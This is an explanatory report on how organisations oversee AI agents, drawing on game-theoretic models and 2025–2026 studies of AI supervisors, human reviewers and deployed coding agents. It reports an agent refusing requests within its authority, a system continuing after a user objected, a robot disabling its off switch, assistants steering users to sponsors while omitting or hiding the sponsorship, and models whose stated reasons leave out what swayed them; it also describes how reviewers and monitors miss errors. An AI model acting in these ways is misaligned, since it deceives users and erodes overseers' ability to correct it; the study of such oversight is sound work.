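In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects, some of them very harmful. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. A principal who has learned nothing still has the right to overrule the agent, but she approves the agent's proposal because a project she chose herself could be much worse.

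This can happen without anyone intending it. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who oversees too many activities to learn much about each one, and so endorses many proposals that do not serve her well. Urgent decisions have a similar effect. Her record might look the same from outside as that of a principal who investigates thoroughly and overrules only irrational choices. A firm that rarely overrules its agent therefore needs to know how much its managers check.

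Their model also gives principals a reason to give up the right to overrule. An agent that expects the principal to reverse its proposals has less reason to investigate. Giving the agent the final say therefore encourages initiative, but the principal loses control over which projects go ahead. A less drastic option is to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

The point about information applies directly to AI agents, but the point about initiative applies less well, because software does not lose motivation when a manager cancels its orders. However, if a developer trains an agent on records of which proposals managers approved, the agent may learn to propose whatever managers find familiar. Frequent overrides could then reduce the number of good but surprising proposals.

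### The off-switch game

Recent models of AI oversight build on a simple game between a human and a robot, described in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether a possible action would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or press the off switch.

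Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that an action is worth 100 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 40 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the human always recognises a harmful action, waiting for her decision is worth 70, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

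The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, waiting is worth 50 if she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, but only 30 if she does so 40 per cent of the time. In the second case, the robot would serve her better by acting at once. Waiting is better only if her error rate is below 30 per cent, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is harmful. The example simplifies by using a fixed error rate, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They illustrate the effect of human error with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

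The game therefore supports deference to an agent only when the reviewer is less reliable than the agent. It also shows the danger of letting the agent decide when that is so, since an overconfident agent would dismiss human objections too readily and one that underrated its own judgement would be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot that is certain about a human's preferences will disable its off switch when the human is not fully rational.

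The model assumes no built-in conflict between robot and human, so any misalignment comes from the difficulty of specifying what the human wants. A purchasing agent built to favour an affiliated supplier would violate this assumption, and making it less certain about the firm's preferences would not necessarily make it act in the firm's interest.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to tasks with many steps. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act alone or ask for help, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

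Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent benefits from acting alone at some step instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The theorem assumes that whenever the human or the agent gains by changing its own behaviour, a shared measure of value also rises. It also assumes that the human does not benefit merely from the agent asking more often. Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the human and the agent identical rewards, but the theorem is then almost automatic, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications for designers to meet, rather than as facts about existing agents.

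The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent has even a small interest of its own. Overman and Bayati calculate how much the human could lose when each player's reward includes a limited private component. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, a private stake of £1 per step could cost the human up to £400. That is a worst case, not a forecast, but it resembles the purchasing example, in which a bias of £30 an order cost the firm £120,000.

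Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a simulated grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava in three places on its usual route. The simulated human could identify unsafe moves but not the route to the goal, so it intervened by picking a random safe move. After training, the agent asked and the human oversaw mainly near the lava. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players' intervention rates fell from about 50 per cent to 28 per cent.

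This result is encouraging for a reviewer less capable than the agent, because the human needed only to recognise danger. But danger was easy to define in the grid. The players shared a reward that penalised unsafe moves, delay and the effort of asking or overseeing, so the human had no reason to replace a safe move with a better one. The furniture maker has the harder task of judging whether a permitted and apparently sensible order was the right one.

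Another test used 144 scenarios in which AI assistants operated tools such as email and smart locks. Overman and Bayati trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the human. The models learned to coordinate at risky points, but no people took part.

### When the agent knows more than the principal

In the off-switch game, the human knows what she wants and the robot has to find out. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the agent also has private information, because only it knows the quality of its proposal.

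Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would probably bring down the stack. The operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the grab is dangerous, and she values it at +430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not. Its expected value to her is therefore +49, so she would let the robot proceed.

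Her decision follows the basic threshold rule. Stopping a dangerous grab saves 840, stopping a safe one loses 430, and in this example overseeing carries no penalty. She should intervene only if the probability of danger exceeds 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent. Since she puts it at 30 per cent, she would trust the robot even if it asked for help. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot does not ask, and the stack falls.

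The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks for help only when it has detected danger. When it asks, the operator therefore knows that the grab is harmful, and she stops it. In Tong's example, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than always letting the robot proceed.

A manager using irrationality review could repeat the operator's mistake by approving an order that looks sensible without wondering why the agent raised it. An agent trained to avoid pointless requests may then stop raising problems. The manager should therefore give the agent's warnings considerable weight, even when the proposal would seem reasonable without them. The warnings also have to be fairly rare, because if the agent asks about every order, its requests don't help the manager distinguish good orders from bad ones.

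Tong assumes that the robot and the operator want the same outcome, which makes the robot's warnings believable. An agent that favours an affiliated supplier would have no reason to warn the manager about that supplier's prices. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the agent is loyal and able to recognise the problem.

When the same situation recurs, the operator can learn from the results. Each time the robot topples a stack, she becomes more suspicious of its next grab, until she is willing to intervene. This eventually corrects her beliefs, but only after the robot has done damage.

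### Taking over a whole task

A principal may need to take over a task rather than reverse a single decision. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which one error makes others more likely. In one example, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later claimed that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step.

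To see whether such errors cluster, they examined 163 sessions of agents writing software and 950 runs of agents doing tasks with competing goals. In both sets, a statistical model that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a similar model that did not. The evidence is provisional because the analysis was exploratory and the labelling of errors in the software sessions was tentative. It also does not prove that one error caused the next, since a difficult task could produce both.

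Yan and colleagues then simulated a project that switches between human and AI control. Each error temporarily raises the rate of later errors, and human checking reduces this effect. Checking and switching cost money, and the AI is cheaper to run. A policy that learned when to switch did better overall than keeping either the human or the AI in control throughout.

The best amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. In simulations that began under AI control, the learned policy left the human in charge 46 per cent of the time in the standard setting. This fell to 1 per cent when errors were half as contagious and rose to 74 per cent when they were one and a half times as contagious. The simulation also assumes that people learn of errors promptly and that their checks work. A firm could not set its own level of human control from these percentages, but it could reasonably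 check an agent more closely after an error, including its decisions that look normal.

Reviewing each decision on its own could miss an error carried over from an earlier one. If a purchasing agent misreads the stock level on Monday, Tuesday's order may look sensible given the wrong figure. The manager has to trace the figure back to find the mistake, and may prefer to pause the agent until someone corrects it.

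### Copies of one model

Errors can also be correlated across separate tasks. Copies of one model have the same training and parameters, so they tend to respond similarly to similar situations. Random variation in their output and differences in their instructions weaken this correlation but do not remove it. Human buyers may share bad habits too, but their experience differs, so ten buyers probably have more varied judgement than ten copies of one agent.

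Suppose a firm's agents place 1,000 orders, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that costs £1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the firm can expect about ten and will almost never see more than twenty. If they all come from a shared flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average loss is £10,000 either way, but the shared flaw could cost the firm £1 million at once.

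A manager who reviews the orders one at a time sees the same 1 per cent risk in both cases. On the earlier figures, the threshold for a £1,000 mistake is 10 per cent, so the manager overrules none of them. That may be sensible if the mistakes are independent. If a shared flaw could bankrupt the firm, the manager should limit how many orders the copies can place before somebody checks the results.

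If an agent's mistakes come from a shared flaw, one bad order is a reason to stop its other orders and reopen earlier ones. If the mistakes are independent, one bad order is no evidence about the next. A firm that runs its own agents can reopen their earlier orders, whereas the courts that overturned UnumProvident's refusals case by case could not reopen other people's claims.

Agreement among copies of an agent is weaker evidence than it looks. If 300 copies recommend the same supplier and the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, averaging their estimates is about as informative as averaging ten independent ones. A copy can also be a poor reviewer because it may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5 per cent of its orders. An independent reviewer that misses a tenth of them lets through 0.5 per cent of orders with a mistake, while a copy that misses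 four-fifths because of shared blind spots lets through 4 per cent. A different model or a person may therefore be a more useful reviewer than a copy that performs better on average.

Shared flaws are easier to find by sampling if they affect many decisions. A random sample of 400 orders out of 10,000 would almost certainly include some with a flaw that affects one order in twenty. But if only one order were disastrous, the sample would have just a 4 per cent chance of including it, and the agent would already have placed it. The furniture maker would need a spending limit or advance approval to prevent such a loss.

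## Experiments on reviewers and on the reasons agents give

The calculations above assumed an error rate for the reviewer. In practice, a manager has to tell an absurd order from a merely surprising one and find out whether the reasons given for the order are true. Researchers tested both abilities in 2025 and 2026, mostly on tasks much simpler than stocking a warehouse.

### Supervisors that could intervene once

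In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether one AI model can stop another's mistakes while the work is under way. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where worker agents refunded customers for late deliveries, carried out product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name, and a change to the promised delivery dates announced in a memo with a dull title. When a worker finished, a program compared its emails, stock changes and refunds with the correct ones, checking refunds to the cent.

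A supervising model followed each run. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or a cancellation, it could let the worker proceed or replace the action with one of its own. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about whether the run would succeed.

Canale and Soulis then replayed each intervention to see whether it had helped. Five times, they restored the simulation to the moment before the intervention, carried out the supervisor's action and let the worker finish alone. They did the same with the worker's original action and subtracted its success rate from the supervisor's. Without this control, supervisors would get credit for reruns that succeeded by luck. When they restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the worker succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

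The test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs it missed (of 62) | Sound runs it interrupted (of 25) | Gain in success on failing runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 3 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 3 | 30.6 |

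The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but the runs often failed anyway. Even the best supervisor raised the success rate on these runs by less than half.

Intervening somewhere in a failing run is also easier than catching the bad choice. A run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so a supervisor had many chances to intervene and could use its one intervention before anything had gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early. In 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. The worker could still make its mistake later. When Canale and Soulis told GPT-6.1 Sol that a run had failed and let it correct any step, its gain rose from 30.6 to 45.2 points. Three of the other supervisors also took both tests and showed no clear difference between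 them. A firm should therefore not assume that a model good at explaining past failures will also be good at preventing them.

Interrupting sound runs did almost no harm. The average effect on success ranged from zero to a gain of 0.8 points, because the supervisor usually issued its own version of a refund or an email and the worker still completed the task. The interruptions wasted some effort, but on average they were not wrongful overrides. They might do more harm in the furniture maker's case, since cancelling a carton order can lose a good price.

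A wrongful override did occur when 13 models reviewed failed runs afterwards. In one run, the worker had calculated every refund correctly but had sent the customer an inadequate email. Nine reviewers replaced the email, and the worker then succeeded in at least four of five replays. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest gain as a live supervisor, instead changed a correct refund of €2.66 to €12.26. The worker then failed all five replays, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

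The mix of runs also makes the supervisors look better than they would if failures were rarer, because 71 per cent of the runs were heading for failure. Suppose a supervisor catches every failing run and interrupts 12 per cent of sound ones, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol did. If only 5 per cent of a firm's runs were going to fail, about seven in ten of the supervisor's interventions would interrupt sound runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the intervention threshold, which in turn depends on how much harm an unnecessary interruption does.

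### Copies, small models and the capability gap

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was both a worker and a supervisor, and its own copies produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Even if it fully repaired the other 21 runs as a supervisor, its gain on those 41 must have averaged at least 15 points. A model can therefore catch some mistakes as a supervisor that it keeps making as a worker, although a copy might be expected to miss the same mistakes. Writing more at each checkpoint than any other supervisor may have helped it.

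DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model with publicly available weights, and the experiment could not distinguish its performance from the leading model's. This is encouraging for a firm that wants a check before every irreversible action, because small models are usually cheap to run.

The results provide much less evidence about a reviewer who is less capable than the agent. All the workers were small models, so the supervisors were probably at least as capable as most of the agents they watched. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and none was stable enough to use.

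The five supervisors made 90 reviews of sound runs by Qwen and interrupted unnecessarily in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 59 reviews of sound runs by weaker workers. Canale and Soulis used these figures to show that the supervisors were not just recognising weak workers by their style and interrupting them. The figures also fit the worry that, when an agent is right, reviewers override it more often if it is more capable. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

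### People reviewing AI output

Human reviewers missed more than half of the errors in a test where the right answer was harder to check. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

The experts revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17 per cent) as after seeing a planted error (21 per cent). An expert could recognise an error, or accept that the AI was right, and still not revise their own rating. A firm that tests its managers should therefore record which orders they cancel as well as which ones they say they doubt.

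*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) also reports that people found a small share of errors. In its three experiments, AI agents planned and analysed measurements alongside a person, who detected 12 per cent of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. The agents caught many errors themselves, and the person may never have had the chance to find those, so the figures don't show how often the person missed an error.

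The person found some errors just by seeing that the results looked wrong. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the sample, and the agents then traced this to a bias in how they chose where to measure. In another, the person noticed that the measurements fell on a grid of 0.05 millimetres although the settings allowed steps of 0.01, and an agent then found a fault in its code. A purchasing manager could likewise notice that most of the cartons now come from one supplier without knowing why the agent prefers it.

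Reviewers find errors more easily when they have something to check them against. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test in which an AI, rather than a person, looked for mistakes in published papers on AI. It found 60 per cent of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. It did best on mathematics and formulas, where it found 67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the text. People confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in real papers, so about one warning in six was false.

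Mistakes that cause trouble outside the laboratory often look like good work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents involving AI systems. In 114 of the 152 failures to catch an error that involved less autonomous systems, the finished output looked correct. The collection cannot show how often reviewers miss errors, because it covers only cases in which somebody failed to catch or repair one. It also includes a different problem for a principal who wants to overrule an agent. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions with less autonomous systems, the system continued after the user objected.

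Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The studies above differ in all three respects, so comparing their rates does not show the effect of the capability gap between reviewer and agent. An experiment could isolate that effect by giving the same decisions to reviewers of different skill, then repeating the test with a stronger agent. The decisions would have to include some that are sound but unfamiliar, since a weak reviewer might reject them.

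### How supervising affects the supervisor

A short test may also overestimate how well a reviewer will do the job over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Their position paper draws mainly on other people's studies.

Part of the problem is automation bias, which leads people to accept what a system proposes even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse, because people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own view. Users may also stop reading what they approve when an agent keeps asking for permission.

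Mitchell and colleagues also describe a slower decline in skill. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Even experts relied on AI too heavily when the task was slightly outside their expertise, such as programming in an unfamiliar language.

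The evidence is suggestive but uneven. Some of it consists of users' own reports, and some comes from tasks such as writing essays. The furniture maker cannot use it to work out how many months of approving orders would make its manager a poor judge of them. But the direction of the effect is a concern for irrationality review, because a manager who rarely intervenes can easily get out of the habit of checking orders. The manager may then find a wider range of orders reasonable simply from having forgotten what cartons should cost.

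If the agent's developer uses approvals as training data, careless approvals could also teach the agent that poor orders are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues call for staff rotation, designs that make reviewers pause, and working practices that preserve reviewers' knowledge of the subject.

The furniture maker could apply this while keeping a deferential standard. Each month, the manager could choose suppliers for ten orders before seeing what the agent chose, then compare the two sets of choices. This would avoid anchoring and keep the manager in practice. The manager would still cancel only the orders that no reasonable buyer could have placed.

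### Choices with no single right answer

The outcome limb works only if the reviewer can separate indefensible choices from defensible ones. Most of these experiments measure the easier task of separating right answers from wrong ones. In *ReplayRCA* each refund had one correct value, and the supervisors' job was to prevent failure, so they had no reason to leave an inferior but defensible action alone.

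Reviewers would reject a wrong refund under either irrationality review or merits review, so a test built from wrong refunds cannot show which standard a principal should use. It also cannot show whether reviewers would apply irrationality review, the more lenient standard, consistently. The judges in *Braganza* disagreed about facts they all had in front of them, and nobody could look up the right answer afterwards.

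A better test would use real purchasing decisions. Twenty experienced buyers could each say which of several orders they find acceptable, which would give a rough range of reasonable choices. The experimenter would then show other managers orders from inside and outside that range, and count the reasonable orders they cancelled and the unreasonable ones they approved. The edges of the range would be debatable, but the results for the clear cases would still be very informative.

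The *EduPanel* figures still give some reason for caution. Its experts could express any level of disagreement, and they missed 56 per cent of the planted errors. If they had rejected only ratings that no competent expert could give, they would presumably have rejected even fewer. But the worst mistakes may be easier to see than the average planted one, so the miss rate for absurd choices could be much lower. Tests with frequent planted errors are also a poor guide to how people perform when a disastrous choice appears once in ten thousand orders.

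### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

Other experiments tested self-serving choices. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour sponsors, which were airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The customer could take a sponsor's flight or an otherwise equal one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

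Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently. The bias came from an instruction, so the results do not show that the models would favour the company without one.

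Asking a model to reason before answering did not reliably reduce sponsored recommendations. Reasoning raised the rate of these recommendations by an average of 17.5 percentage points for customers who seemed well off. It lowered the rate by an average of 9 points for customers who seemed poor, but that decrease could have been due to chance.

The outcome limb would catch many of these recommendations if the reviewer saw both fares, because few reasonable people would pay nearly double for an equal flight. Reading the assistant's explanation would be less useful, because an explanation can be accurate and still leave out the fact that a flight is sponsored. In a second experiment, the customer asked for a particular flight and the assistant could mention a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when the models mentioned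 the sponsored flight, they omitted the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, even though it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted.

### When the sponsored choice is a reasonable one

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested 2,012 people on a choice with no obviously wrong answer. Each participant picked an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so these were no worse than the others on average. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

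The researchers also asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
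| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| From a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The most useful comparison is between chatbots. Listing sponsored books first had little effect on how often people chose them, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. Warning people made no statistically significant difference to what they chose. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive but halved the detection score. The five models the researchers used behaved similarly.

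A reviewer looking at one participant's choice of book would find no reason to overturn it. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so many people apparently still liked what they had chosen.

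Pattern review would do better. Out of 20 choices, a person would pick about four sponsored books by chance and about twelve with the persuading chatbot. If the estimate of four is right, twelve or more would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But the reviewer would need to know which books were sponsored, and an ordinary customer usually does not.

The bias can also enter before the agent compares anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a simulated shopping assistant whose questions favour a sponsor. The assistant asks customers about a feature on which the sponsor's product excels, but not about one they care about more. A separate program then makes the recommendation without knowing who the sponsor is. That program can follow the evidence faithfully and still recommend the worse product. The researcher built this bias into the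 questions, and the test involved no real customers, so the study shows that the method can work but not that companies use it.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the furniture maker how much it values punctual delivery but never asks about the risk of damp cartons. Its comparison of suppliers could then be thorough and honest but still slanted. A manager applying the process limb would have to examine both which questions the agent asked and how it used the answers.

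### Changing the instructions

When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often in over 90 per cent of cases.

A more concrete request worked better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens, asking for a table, removed the preference for sponsored recommendations in every model, except in a test where the sponsored product was itself harmful. A table probably helps because it puts the prices next to each other, so the customer does not have to trust the assistant's opinion. The furniture maker could require a table of quotes with every order, but this would not help if the agent had left a supplier out of its search.

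In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model, a written contract setting out its duties of loyalty, care and obedience. The model passed all three scenarios testing whether a supplier's payments would influence it, but three cases are far too few to establish that such contracts work. It also failed 7 of 40 consumer scenarios overall, partly because it refused requests that were within its authority. A principal who stresses loyalty may therefore get an agent that refuses more of the work it is authorized to do.

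### Preferences that nobody requested

Some biases appear without any instruction to favour anyone. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five AI models and some people chose between items described by people and items described by AI. The models picked the product GPT-4 had described between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people.

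The reanalysis found no detectable tendency for a model to prefer its own writing to that of other models, and any such tendency was probably no larger than about 4 percentage points. The models seem to favour similar prose, perhaps because they had similar training, although the data do not establish the cause. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and says readers should take that into account, but the underlying counts are public.

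This could affect the furniture maker even if nobody pays its agent a commission. A supplier that has AI rewrite its catalogue might win orders over a supplier with better cartons. The agent would explain the choice by citing features in the catalogue, and those features might be real.

A model's apparent loyalty to its developer can depend on the identity assigned in its prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated good things more strongly with the company behind their assigned identity than with its rivals. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favored the company behind that identity instead. This happened even with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented maker, Ramp AI. Training may have produced the general tendency, but the prompt determined which company the model favored. The test measured associations between words,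 so it does not show that a purchasing agent would spend a client's money on its developer's products.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in decisions with more serious consequences. They had seven models decide which candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. For each possible influence, such as the applicant's name, religion or writing style, they made two versions of an application meant to differ only in that respect. They then tested whether the model accepted one version more often than the other, using 766 to 2,500 applications.

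The researchers found influences that shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Nobody had told the models to favour these applicants. The influences probably came from training, though the experiment did not trace their cause. Some edits may also have changed more than the researchers intended. An AI judge removed 42 per cent of the candidate influences for that reason, but it may have missed some.

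### Whether stated reasons mention what changed the answer

Arcuschin and colleagues reported a factor as an influence only if the models mentioned it in their written reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where it had changed the decision.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

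Either explanation would satisfy a manager who read only that one. The debts were relevant, the figures were correct and a cautious lender could have approved or refused the loan. The manager would have to compare the two to see that something irrelevant might have affected the result.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 85 per cent of these biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method never wrongly reported the bias as hidden.

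Earlier researchers put the influence in the question itself. In a typical test, they added a hint that pointed to one answer and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. This shows that the models often left out the hint's influence, but it does not show that they meant to deceive anyone.

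Reasoning can also stay much the same while the conclusion reverses. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the written reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. With each model's statement of what it was relying on removed, reasoning for opposite answers was 96 per cent as similar as reasoning for matching answers. Most of the explanation would have supported either answer, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed when its answer did.

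*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that did not reason at length, although the test used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. But Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden biases in loan decisions when they compared a reasoning model with a related model that lacked its reasoning training. A model can easily mention a hint because it is a distinct piece of text, whereas a slight preference for formal writing may leave nothing obvious to report.

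Models also differ in which factors they mention. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 per cent. But Grok sometimes mentioned such a factor only to call it irrelevant, and a reviewer would still have to test whether that was true.

### Applying the process limb without trusting the explanation

These results weaken any version of the process limb that relies on stated reasons. If the reviewer only checks that an explanation mentions the relevant matters, an agent influenced by a commission, a catalogue's prose or an applicant's religion will often pass. An agent's admission that it considered an irrelevant factor is still useful evidence against its decision, but the absence of such an admission is only weak evidence in the decision's favour.

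A firm can instead apply the English rule for decisions with mixed reasons by running its agent again without the suspect factor. This works only if the firm kept the original information and can still use the same version of the model.

A test that swaps the supplier names on otherwise identical quotes, for example, can take many runs. If the agent's choice moves towards the affiliated supplier in 7 per cent of the pairs and away from it in 3 per cent, the firm would need about 500 pairs to have a good chance of showing that the names matter. Running them might be cheap, but the result would establish a tendency across many orders, and the manager still could not say which orders it had affected.

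The test also detects only the influences that somebody thinks to vary. Swapping names could expose a preference for an affiliate, but the firm would also have to rewrite the catalogues to expose a preference for polished catalogue prose.

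## How deployed agents were supervised in 2025 and 2026

Records from deployed agents show how people supervise them in real work rather than on tasks set by a researcher. Most of these records come from programming, where people adopted agents first.

### From approving actions to watching for trouble

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

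People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

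Experienced users had moved towards letting agents work and intervening only when needed, but they did not wait for the agent to make an irrational choice. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

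Some of these agents had probably chosen sensibly on the facts they had, like the purchasing agent whose supplier's factory burned down. Stopping a coding agent also does very little harm, so fairly weak doubts can justify it.

The comparison between beginners and experienced users has weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it.

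Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time. A user who picks one is making the decision, not reviewing one the agent made.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes left some chance of correction if somebody noticed them.

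### Approving almost everything

By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action worked badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

A careful reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have taken less care than real users. But the decline fits what Anthropic's *How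 we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

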